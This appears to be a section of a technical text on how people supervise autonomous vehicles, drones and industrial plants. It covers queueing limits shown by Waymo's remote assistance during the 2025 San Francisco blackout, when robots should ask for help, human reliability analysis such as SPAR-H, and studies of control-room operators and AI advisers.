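Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, explain that researchers base it on two quantities, activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form,

**fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time**

Activity time is how long a machine works usefully between instructions, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on each instruction. If a delivery robot works for ten minutes between instructions and each instruction takes 30 seconds, one person can supervise 20 robots.

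Experience in Seoul roughly fits the formula. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone on Seoul streets* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Korea Times report on robots that Woowa Brothers had run for two years. Interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of the original number, while robots per operator rose from two or three to more than 20. If each intervention still took as long as before, the formula would give 16 to 24 robots per operator.

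Interaction time includes the time an operator needs to work out what is happening around a vehicle they have not been watching. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the context-switch cost. If it took 10 of the 30 seconds in the delivery example, halving it would raise the fan-out from 20 to 24.

An operator working at full fan-out has no spare time, so requests that arrive together have to wait. Queueing theory describes how long. The load on a group of agents is the share of their time that requests take up:

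**load = requests per hour × hours per request ÷ number of agents**

If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time (in the standard model, the times follow an exponential distribution), the average wait for a single agent is

**average wait = average handling time × load ÷ (1 − load)**

The wait grows rapidly as the load approaches 100%. Agents who share one queue do much better, because a request waits only when all of them are busy. With an average handling time of 30 seconds, the standard formulas give these waits:

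| Load | One agent | 70 agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | Almost none |
| 80% | 2 min | 0.1 s |
| 90% | 4.5 min | About 1 s |
| 95% | 9.5 min | About 5 s |

Sharing a queue is therefore efficient, and a company could run its agents close to capacity for months without noticing a problem. But the calculation assumes that cars need help independently of one another. If something causes many cars to need help at once, the load can exceed 100%, and the queue grows for as long as the load stays above 100%.

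Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo has not published an average handling time. At an assumed 30 seconds per request, each agent could handle 120 requests an hour and the whole group 8,400, or 2.8 per car. The true capacity could be higher, since Waymo told Markey that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, or lower, since some of the 70 belong to a team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

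Now assume 1,500 cars are stuck and each sends a request every five minutes. That makes 18,000 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 9,600 an hour. To keep up, Waymo would need 150 agents, or the 70 would have to answer each request in 14 seconds.

The backlog would not grow forever if a car could have only one request open at a time. If each car sent a new request five minutes after its last answer, the queue would level off at about 730 cars, each waiting a little over five minutes, which is a long time to block a junction.

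### Drone pilots with larger fleets

Queueing formulas treat an operator's speed and accuracy as fixed, but both may decline as the fleet grows. Xu and colleagues tested this with six experienced drone pilots, whose headsets showed a 3D miniature of five buildings. The pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute inspections, and could fly one by hand when it lost its GPS position or redirect it to another wall. Three times in each inspection, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked what the drones were doing, why any had stopped and which were likely to stop next.

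| Drones | Awareness of drone status (out of 1) | Workload (out of 10) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness fell mostly as the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones, while output per drone hardly changed. A company that chose its fleet size by output would therefore have doubled the fleet without noticing that its pilots knew less about it. With 15 drones, pilots largely stopped planning and reacted to alerts. One said he could work on strategy with few drones, but in a large fleet "my priority is to keep everyone safe".

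The drop in output at 15 drones may have come from the drones running out of work rather than from overload, since those fleets inspected about 480 of the 532 points on average. GPS failures also became more frequent as the fleet grew. The study had only six pilots, so its averages are rough and it cannot establish a safe number of drones. Most of the professionals thought five was realistic for real flights.

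### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally send an agent a confirmation request. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

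The city's account is less favourable. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reported on a hearing in March 2026 at which officials described what had happened:

- More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two themselves.
- At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.
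- Waymo's replies to the city were slow, and one took almost an hour.

Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once. Waymo apologised at the hearing and attributed the slow replies to the surge in requests, which also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has per remote operator.

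The opening section showed how an average failure rate misleads when demands cluster in difficult conditions. Here the clustering itself caused the failure, because agents who might have answered correctly could not answer in time. For a remote operator,

**probability of failure on a demand = probability of a late answer + probability of an answer in time × probability that it is wrong**

Suppose agents answer wrongly 1% of the time. If 0.1% of answers come late on an ordinary day, about 1.1% are wrong or late. If half come late during a blackout, that rises to 50.5%, and training agents to be more accurate would hardly reduce it.

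Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The design of the cars mattered too, since stopping to wait for an answer is safe only in a suitable place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

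Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This suits the problem well, since the cars were all sending much the same request and one decision could answer it for the whole fleet. However, an error in the shared information could affect every car at once.

### Deciding when to ask

Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. A request costs more when agents are busy, and a good rule for asking should reflect this. In theory, a robot should ask when

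**(probability that the robot is wrong − probability that the operator is wrong) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking**

Suppose the robot is wrong 5% of the time and the operator 2%, and a mistake is as bad as an hour's delay. Asking the operator then saves the equivalent of 108 seconds on average, so it is worthwhile if the answer takes 30 seconds but not if it takes five minutes. If a mistake were ten times as bad, the robot should wait the five minutes. The calculation should also include the delay to every other machine in the queue, which the robot cannot observe.

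The rule needs a trustworthy probability that the robot is wrong. Software is often overconfident, and may be right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even with unreliable confidence scores. It produces a short list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − ε:

1. Collect n past situations in which the right answer is known.
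2. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, list every answer to which the software gives a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If the list has exactly one answer, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 99 past situations and an ε of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the robot lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A delivery robot at a blocked path might assign 0.55 to going left, 0.35 to going right and 0.10 to waiting. Going left and going right are both listed, so the robot asks for help. If it had assigned 0.80 to going left, it would have gone left without asking.

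The right answer is missing from the list in at most a share ε of situations, on average. This also limits how often the robot acts alone and gets it wrong. Allowing for the operator's mistakes,

**probability of a wrong action ≤ ε + share of situations in which the robot asks × probability that the operator is then wrong**

If ε is 1%, the robot asks in 20% of situations, and the operator gets 2% of those wrong, the limit is 1.4%. A smaller ε requires more data. For an ε of 0.1%, designers need at least 999 past situations, and with fewer the robot would always have to ask.

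The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the old ones, and a citywide blackout does not. It is also an average, so a robot could meet a 1% error limit and still be wrong every time it encounters a rare hazard, such as a school bus with an unusual signal. The method also does not limit how many robots ask for help at once. In an unfamiliar event, the lists may get longer across the whole fleet, and the robots would then send the most requests when the agents have the least time.

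### Deciding whom to help first

When requests exceed capacity, the order of answering matters. If each car's cost of waiting builds up steadily, agents can keep the total cost low by always taking the request with the highest

**priority = cost of each minute's wait ÷ minutes needed to help**

Suppose a car blocking an ambulance incurs a penalty of 100 units a minute and takes four minutes to move. Its priority is 100 divided by 4, or 25. A car in a quiet lane that incurs 5 units a minute and takes half a minute to move has a priority of 10, so the car blocking the ambulance comes first. If the quiet car took only six seconds to move, its priority would be 50 and the agent should deal with it first.

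The rule treats cars as independent, but Smith saw in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may have to move one car before advice to the next can help, so the software that ranks requests must account for the cars' relative positions. Smith also suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning excess requests are inadequate, and that a poor system can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo told the city that it had since created a triage system.

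Peng and colleagues' FleetAgent ranks vehicles even if they have not requested help. Each vehicle sends a compact description of the road, the objects it has detected and its planned path. A language model on a central server explains the situation to the operator and gives the plan an urgency score. A score of 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means an immediate safety problem.

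The researchers trained the model on recordings of human driving in which they had replaced some of the drivers' paths with a different type of manoeuvre, such as speeding up where the driver had kept a steady speed. Another language model drafted explanations and scores, and people checked them. FleetAgent had a 19.9% lower "intervention failure rate" than a general-purpose model that received the same kind of information as text. Its messages were about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for raw images, which makes them easier to send over a congested network.

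This approach could catch some silent failures, such as a high-confidence plan to drive into a car the software has detected. It could not catch an error like the one in Tempe, where the software misinterpreted its sensor data, because FleetAgent receives only the vehicle's own interpretation of the scene. The reported tests measure the model's output, so they do not show whether operators with such a ranking would help the right vehicles sooner.

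### What companies disclose

An outsider would need to know how often vehicles request help, how long agents take and how often agents are wrong to estimate how often remote assistance fails. Markey's report found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often agents intervene. Waymo replied that the raw number is not material to judging its software, partly because most requests resolve themselves, and that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead.

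Those are reasonable objections to ranking companies by the number of requests, but the rate of demands is half of the accident formula in the opening section. Companies could avoid the problem by reporting only requests that an agent answered and that changed what the vehicle did, along with the share of answers that were wrong. Some already collect similar data. Tesla audits a random sample of cases to check whether its operators acted correctly, and May Mobility searches its records for sessions that agents could have handled better.

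Such data could show how the agents' work changes over time. At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. When the software learns to handle routine cases, agents are left with a different and perhaps harder set, as Bainbridge would have predicted, so their error rate from 2022 would be a poor guide to their error rate today.

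The companies were more open about network delay:

| Company | One-way delay reported to Markey's office |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US agents, 250 ms for overseas agents |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures |

The report treats these differences as a serious risk, citing research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous. An extra tenth of a second matters little when an agent takes several seconds to understand a scene, and delay destabilises continuous steering, which giving advice does not involve. Network delay matters more for Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figure for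 its delay. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Waymo is the only one of the seven with overseas agents. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence rather than a US one. The report calls this an unprecedented risk because the rules of the road differ between countries. But a licence is only indirect evidence of competence, and a test of how accurately agents read American road scenes would be more informative.

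Working hours also vary. Staff at Aurora work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate these practices and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers did in the same areas. That figure should include any such crashes caused by bad advice from remote staff, so remote assistance is unlikely to have caused many. But the figure counts only these serious crashes, so it leaves out the bus incident in Austin and the delayed ambulance in San Francisco.

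## Diagnosing faults in control rooms

The operator of a power grid, nuclear plant or waterworks has to work out what is wrong, whereas a remote assistant usually responds to a specific request from a vehicle. When alarms go off, the operator must infer their cause, choose a procedure, carry it out and check whether the system responds as expected. If it doesn't, the diagnosis may have been wrong, and the operator has to start again with less time.

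Suppose a low-level alarm sounds for a tank of treated water. The operator checks the flow into the tank and finds it normal. The calculation that shared-control software uses to update its beliefs about a person, known as Bayes' rule, shows how much this should change the diagnosis. With invented but plausible numbers, multiplying the first two percentages in each row and scaling the results to total 100% gives the last column:

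| Cause | Before the check | Chance of seeing normal inflow | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck inlet valve | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Faulty level sensor | 40% | 95% | 76% |
| Leak | 10% | 95% | 19% |

A faulty sensor is now the most likely explanation, but an operator who dismissed the alarm would be ignoring a leak about one time in five. Sending someone to read the gauge on the tank would settle whether there is a leak.

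An alarm flood makes diagnosis much harder. One failed power supply can stop several pumps, and each pump then sets off its own pressure and flow alarms. An operator who treats twenty such alarms as twenty independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident in the diagnosis. The operator also has little time to think. A common industry rule of thumb defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each.

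At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes of the accident. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators mistakenly concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, a sensible procedure for that fault.

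### The 2003 blackout

Too few alarms can be just as misleading. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without telling anyone. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the resulting blackout reconstructed the afternoon:

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | Normal operation | Alarm software stops |
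| 2:32 pm | A line has briefly disconnected and reconnected | A neighbouring company phones about it, but the operators have had no alarm |
| 3:05 pm | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 3:32 pm | A second line does the same | No alarm |
| 3:41 pm | A third line does the same | No alarm |
| 3:42 pm | Other lines are overloading | An operator tells support staff that the computers do not seem to be updating |
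| 4:06 pm | A fourth major line disconnects and failures spread across the region | Too late to act |

About 50 million people lost power. The investigators found that cutting off roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had an hour to do this after the first line failed, but for most of that hour they did not know anything was wrong. The company's computer staff knew a server had failed and restarted it at 3:08 pm, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

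It may seem strange that phone calls did not alert the operators sooner. But if they trusted the alarm system, its silence was strong evidence that the callers were mistaken. Let p be the probability that a line is out, judged from a call alone, and b the probability that the alarm system is dead. If a working system always sounds, then

**probability that the line is out, given a call but no alarm = (p × b) ÷ (p × b + 1 − p)**

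If operators think a grid fault is 90% likely before they consider that their alarms are silent, how much the silence should reassure them depends on how far they trust the alarm system. Assuming a working system always reports a fault, the probability of a fault drops to 0.9% if the chance that the system is broken is one in a thousand, but only to 82% if that chance is 50%. The operators therefore needed a reason to doubt the alarm system more than they needed another call about the grid. A regular test signal that visibly stops when the software fails would give them one. Bainbridge had asked who would notice a broken alarm twenty years earlier.

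### From nuclear handbooks to SPAR-H

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to make errors in tasks such as diagnosing control-room faults. It developed around nuclear technology. Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories created the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge, and assigns an error probability to each. The US Reactor Safety Study applied THERP to nuclear power plants in 1975, and Swain and Guttmann published the full handbook in 1983.

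SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, is a quicker method. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Gertman and colleagues published the manual in 2005. Analysts start with a base probability and adjust it for eight performance shaping factors. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, divide the work into five steps:

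1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. The base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Most tasks need both, since people rarely act without first deciding something.
2. Rate the eight factors, leaving each one at its normal value unless there is enough information to judge it and it clearly affects performance.
3. Multiply the base probability by the factors.
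4. Raise the result if the error follows an earlier, related one.
5. Apply a minimum value, so that no operator appears almost perfect.

The manual gives these multipliers for diagnosis. A normal rating is always 1.

| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate means certain failure | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
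| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; missing 50 | Based on symptoms 0.5 |
| Interface | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit means certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2; good practice is rated separately | Good 0.8 |

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces many of the multipliers to THERP. Where THERP had no suitable figure, SPAR-H's developers relied on expert judgement.

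### A worked example

Take an operator under high stress (2), facing a highly complex fault (5) with a poor interface (10). The multipliers give 100, and 100 × 0.01 is 1, or certain failure. To avoid such results, SPAR-H uses a correction when three or more factors are worse than normal. If M is the product of all the multipliers, then

**error probability = (base × M) ÷ (base × (M − 1) + 1)**

This gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.5. The correction in effect multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the result can never exceed 1. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 100 makes them roughly even. If the same conditions also affect the action, its error probability is about 0.09. SPAR-H adds the two probabilities to get 0.59.

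The correction applies only from the third adverse factor onwards, so adding that factor can barely change the error probability or even lower it. Without the stress, the product is 50 and simple multiplication already gives 0.5, so high stress adds almost nothing. A poor interface and low training, each with a multiplier of 10, give an error probability of 1, but adding high stress triggers the correction and lowers the result to 0.67. Using the correction every time would remove this anomaly, giving 0.50 without high stress and 0.67 with it.

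The choice of factors matters more. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice, for example by penalising a task once for its complexity and again for the extra time the complexity takes. They also note that stress often results from complexity, lack of time or poor procedures. An analyst who decides that the poor interface causes the complexity and stress, and counts only the interface, would get 0.1 instead of 0.5, and both answers are defensible.

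A small difference in available time can produce a similar jump. In SPAR-H, an operator has extra time for diagnosis only if the time available exceeds both the time normally needed and 30 minutes. Someone who normally needs 20 minutes therefore has a base error probability of 0.01 with 29 minutes available and 0.001 with 31. Whaley and colleagues caution against letting overly precise time estimates decide such cases.

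In the 2003 blackout, the alarms had failed, so an analyst should rate the interface as missing or misleading, which alone gives an error probability of 0.5. Crediting the operators with extra time because they had an hour would lower it to 0.05. That would be a mistake, because they could not use the hour for diagnosis while they believed the grid was healthy. *Scenario-Based Human Factors Modelling of Safety-Security Escalation in Critical Socio-Technical Systems* argues that conventional risk assessments often treat human performance as stable, even though a disruption can worsen information and increase mental demands at the same time. Its examples from rail signalling and defence illustrate this effect but do not measure it.

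SPAR-H is more careful about errors that follow one another. Suppose a supervisor checks the operator's diagnosis and, working independently, would miss an error 1% of the time. If the operator is already wrong and the supervisor has seen the same misleading screen, the chance of a second mistake is higher. SPAR-H takes its formulas for this from THERP:

| Dependence on the first error | Probability of the second error | If it would be 1% alone |
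|---|---|---|
| None | P | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Even low dependence makes the supervisor about six times as likely to miss the error. Analysts could use the same formulas to estimate the value of a second operator in a test car or a second remote agent.

### Testing predictions against real crews

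For decades, analysts produced such numbers with little evidence of whether they were right. In *The International HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Dang and colleagues (2014) tested several methods by comparing analysts' predictions of how crews would cope with simulated accidents against the crews' actual performance in HAMMLAB, a nuclear control-room simulator at Halden in Norway.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that some predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another. It describes the spread between calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", apparently meaning a factor approaching 1,000. For a plant with one demand a year and no other safeguard, a difference that large could separate an accident every two years from one every 2,000 years.

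The disagreement came from the analysts as well as the methods. The methods gave too little guidance, so the depth of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience. The NRC then supported a second study with crews in a US nuclear plant's simulator, and its findings were largely the same. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance*, also compared predictions that different analysts made with the same method. Such comparisons matter because a method is not reliable enough for a safety case if its results depend on who applies it.

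Simulator studies can expose large errors, but they are a poor check on small probabilities. If ten crews all handle a fault correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. Simulator studies are therefore most informative about difficult situations in which many crews fail.

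NRC staff have since developed another method for assessing events and plant conditions, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe. It separates running out of time from making a mistake:

**error probability = 1 − (1 − P_t) × (1 − P_c)**

P_t is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has, and P_c is the probability of an error even with enough time. If P_t is 5% and P_c is 2%, the total is 6.9%. Analysts can describe the time needed and the time available as ranges, which avoids the sudden jump at 30 minutes in SPAR-H. They still have to judge the ranges and which mistakes are plausible, so they can still disagree even with a better formula.

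### Better alarms and an AI adviser

An alternative to estimating error probabilities from tables is to measure them. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. They analysed data from 87 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. Each participant faced three faults:

- **Failed pressure control.** The automatic control of nitrogen flow into a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the flow by hand.
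- **Failed nitrogen supply.** The operator had to switch to a slow backup and regulate a pump while it started.
- **Overheating reactor.** A cooling fault set off an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

One group had no special support. A second had alarms sorted by priority, a third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, and estimated these chances of success:

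| Support | Failed pressure control | Failed nitrogen supply | Overheating reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| Prioritised alarms | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% |
| All of these and the AI adviser | 98% | 91% | 31% |

In the alarm flood, people with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those without (p = 0.034). The two groups had about the same number of alarms, so the advantage may have come from knowing which ones mattered. The benefit is plausible but needs confirming, because this was one of 31 statistical tests comparing these groups, and we would expect one or two to reach p < 0.05 by chance.

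People with the AI adviser reacted to and recovered from the two tank faults sooner than the group with on-screen procedures, and they had fewer alarms. When the nitrogen supply failed, they also adjusted the pump more accurately and had less serious outcomes. However, their error rate was not significantly lower for any of the three faults. In the first, almost everyone succeeded anyway. In the alarm flood, where help was most needed, the adviser made no clear difference to performance.

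The researchers' second model, a logistic regression, is more favourable to the adviser. Its estimated chance of success in the flood rises steadily from 31% with no support to 45% with the adviser. But the model has a single coefficient for the level of support, so each addition must shift the odds of success in the same direction for every fault. It therefore cannot represent an adviser that helps with a simple fault and fails with a complex one. The Bayesian network can, but its estimates for each group are based on only 21 to 23 people. Neither model is sufficient evidence that the adviser reduces errors in an alarm flood.

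These results also give a rough check on SPAR-H. About 65% of participants failed to manage the overheating reactor, while the worked example for high stress, high complexity and a poor interface gave a failure probability of 0.5. Adding a multiplier of 10 for inexperience would raise the SPAR-H estimate to 0.91. It is reassuring that the estimates are of the right order of magnitude, but results from a fault that most students failed to manage are weak evidence about the rare errors of trained crews.

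An adviser's suggestion has no effect unless the operator accepts it. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) gave air traffic controllers what looked like computer advice on keeping aircraft apart. Some of it was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted advice that matched their own approach more often and responded to it faster. This could limit how much an AI adviser improves decisions, because its advice is most valuable when the operator would have done something else. Matching advice to the operator's approach might increase acceptance without correcting many mistakes. Operators may also accept bad advice because they trust the machine too much, which is known as automation bias, so a useful trial needs to include both good and bad advice.

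### Predicting errors from behaviour

Amazu and colleagues also studied whether a control room could detect when an operator was about to fail. Eye trackers and caps that record brain activity are intrusive, so the researchers used data that a plant's computers could log anyway, such as how many alarms sounded, how many the operator acknowledged and how many screens the operator opened.

Their best model correctly classified 89.5% of cases as successes or failures. It detected 78% of the failures, and 84% of its predictions of failure were right. These results are less impressive because the fault alone predicts most outcomes. Predicting that everyone would fail in the alarm flood and succeed otherwise would have been right about 82% of the time. Failures were also common in the experiment, at 28% of cases. If only 1% of cases were failures, about 12% of the model's warnings would be correct,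 for the reason given in the section on monitoring.

The number of alarms was the best predictor of error, ahead of the type of fault. Reaction time, measured from the start of the fault until the operator switched the relevant control to manual, did not predict error. Similarly, drivers who respond quickly when taking over a car do not necessarily handle the rest of the takeover well.

The alarm count covered the whole scenario, including any alarms that sounded because the operator had already made a mistake. This could make the model look better at prediction than it would be in a live control room. A fair test would be whether the model could warn a supervisor in time to help, using only data from the first few minutes. The researchers plan to develop models that update as events unfold.

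With the operators' own ratings added to the analysis, low situation awareness and high workload predicted errors, but training and familiarity did not. The experiment could show little about the effect of training, because most participants were students with similar backgrounds and their training varied little.

### What experience changes

*Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations for systemic resilience assessment* (Simone, Bortolini and colleagues, 2025) compared experts and novices at an experimental plant in Ancona, Italy. The plant imitates oil and gas extraction but uses water and air for safety. Experts had worked there for more than a year and novices for less.

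In one scenario, a sensor falsely reported a low water level in a tank. The automatic controller closed the outlet in response, so the real level rose while the screen showed the opposite. The operator had to notice the contradiction, switch off the automatic control, shut the plant down and recalibrate the sensor. In the other scenario, a false low pressure reading caused the controller to trap air in the tank.

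| Average time | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| To notice the false level | 262 s | 434 s |
| To restore the plant afterwards | 31 s | 31 s |
| To notice the false pressure | 238 s | 289 s |
| To restore the plant afterwards | 1,591 s | 1,597 s |

Experience helped operators notice the fault, but not repair it once they knew what was wrong. This is probably because experts had a better sense of how the plant normally behaved, whereas both groups could follow the same repair procedure. The novices' detection times for the false water level also varied almost twice as much as the experts'. The larger effect of experience on noticing the fault fits SPAR-H's multipliers for inexperience, which are 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action.

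The published p-values greatly overstate the strength of this evidence. One is about 10⁻¹²⁰, but it comes from 500 simulated runs that reused the operators' recorded behaviour. Resampling adds no new operators, so the uncertainty still depends on how many took part and how much they differed. Simone and colleagues also tracked where operators stood, using a motion sensor at the pelvis, and manually classified their movements as detection or repair. This shows when someone inspected a piece of equipment, but not what they thought was wrong with it.

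A plant that tests its staff only on repair procedures could find no difference between a novice and an expert, even though the novice might let a tank fill for nearly three minutes longer. Training should include false readings that operators have to discover for themselves, because announcing the fault would leave out the part of the task where experience mattered.

### Simulating a water-plant operator

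Experiments with people are slow, and no one can run thousands of emergencies with the same crew. *Modeling Human-Cyber Interactions in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical/Industrial Control Systems* (Ngo, DeAngelis and Garcia, 2022) proposes simulating the operator as well as the plant. In its process, CHIMPS (Cyber-Human Interaction Modeling for Cyber-Physical Systems), the designer chooses which human actions directly affect the plant, builds a plant simulator, connects it to a model of the operator and then runs experiments to examine the operator's decisions.

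In a small example based on a water treatment testbed, a simulated operator managed the water flowing into and out of a tank and tried to keep the plant running normally. Its decisions came from DASH, a program that models human behaviour as a mixture of deliberate reasoning and instinctive responses. Another program passed messages between the operator and the plant, so each action changed the state of the tank, which then influenced the next decision.

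This arrangement could help engineers trace how an accident develops. They might give the simulated operator a false tank level and see whether it opens the wrong valve, how long the mistake lasts and which extra reading would lead it to reconsider. An HRA table shows none of this because it gives only one probability for the whole episode. To keep the number of possible actions manageable, Ngo and colleagues modelled only one operator and the actions needed to run the plant. They left out conversations with colleagues, though the computer staff's failure to talk to the operators was a large part of the problem in the 2003 blackout.

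CHIMPS does not yet provide evidence about real operators. The researchers acknowledge that it has no explicit step for checking whether the simulated decisions are valid. Running the program a million times would give a precise error rate for the simulated operator, but that rate could still be wrong for a person. Checking it would require giving human operators the same screens and faults and comparing their decisions with the program's.

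## Fitting operator models and testing them

Like CHIMPS, every operator model needs to be compared with real people because it contains numbers that somebody had to choose, such as a delay, a value of β or a stress multiplier.

### Where the numbers come from

In tracking experiments like those behind the crossover model, researchers can disturb the signal with several sine waves added together, so that the operator cannot anticipate it. When the stick sets the machine's speed, the operator responds to the error itself, so nearly all the lag in the response is delay:

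**delay = phase lag ÷ (360° × frequency)**

A lag of 45° at half a cycle per second means a delay of 0.25 seconds. Researchers can use similar experiments to time separate stages of perception. Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022) report in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* that people take about 110 milliseconds to perceive speed with central vision but only 60 with peripheral vision.

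Adding parameters does not always improve a model. The optimal control model describes a pilot who tries to keep both tracking errors and abrupt stick movements small. According to Scibilia and colleagues, it has matched data little better than simpler models, which suggests that it has more parameters than the data can determine. Its penalty for abrupt movement also produces the same kind of lag as slow muscles, so a pilot who avoids abrupt movements looks much like one who cannot move the stick any faster.

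Researchers usually fit decision models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable. If an operator catches 18 of 20 simulated faults, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the detection rate is 90%. The recordings can come from a simulator, which can repeat the same hazard for every operator, or from field logs, which capture real consequences but often omit what the operator saw. Field logs can be very large. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route recommendations by 16 to 24%. No such archive exists for rare emergencies, so analysts rely on expert judgement, as in many of SPAR-H's multipliers.

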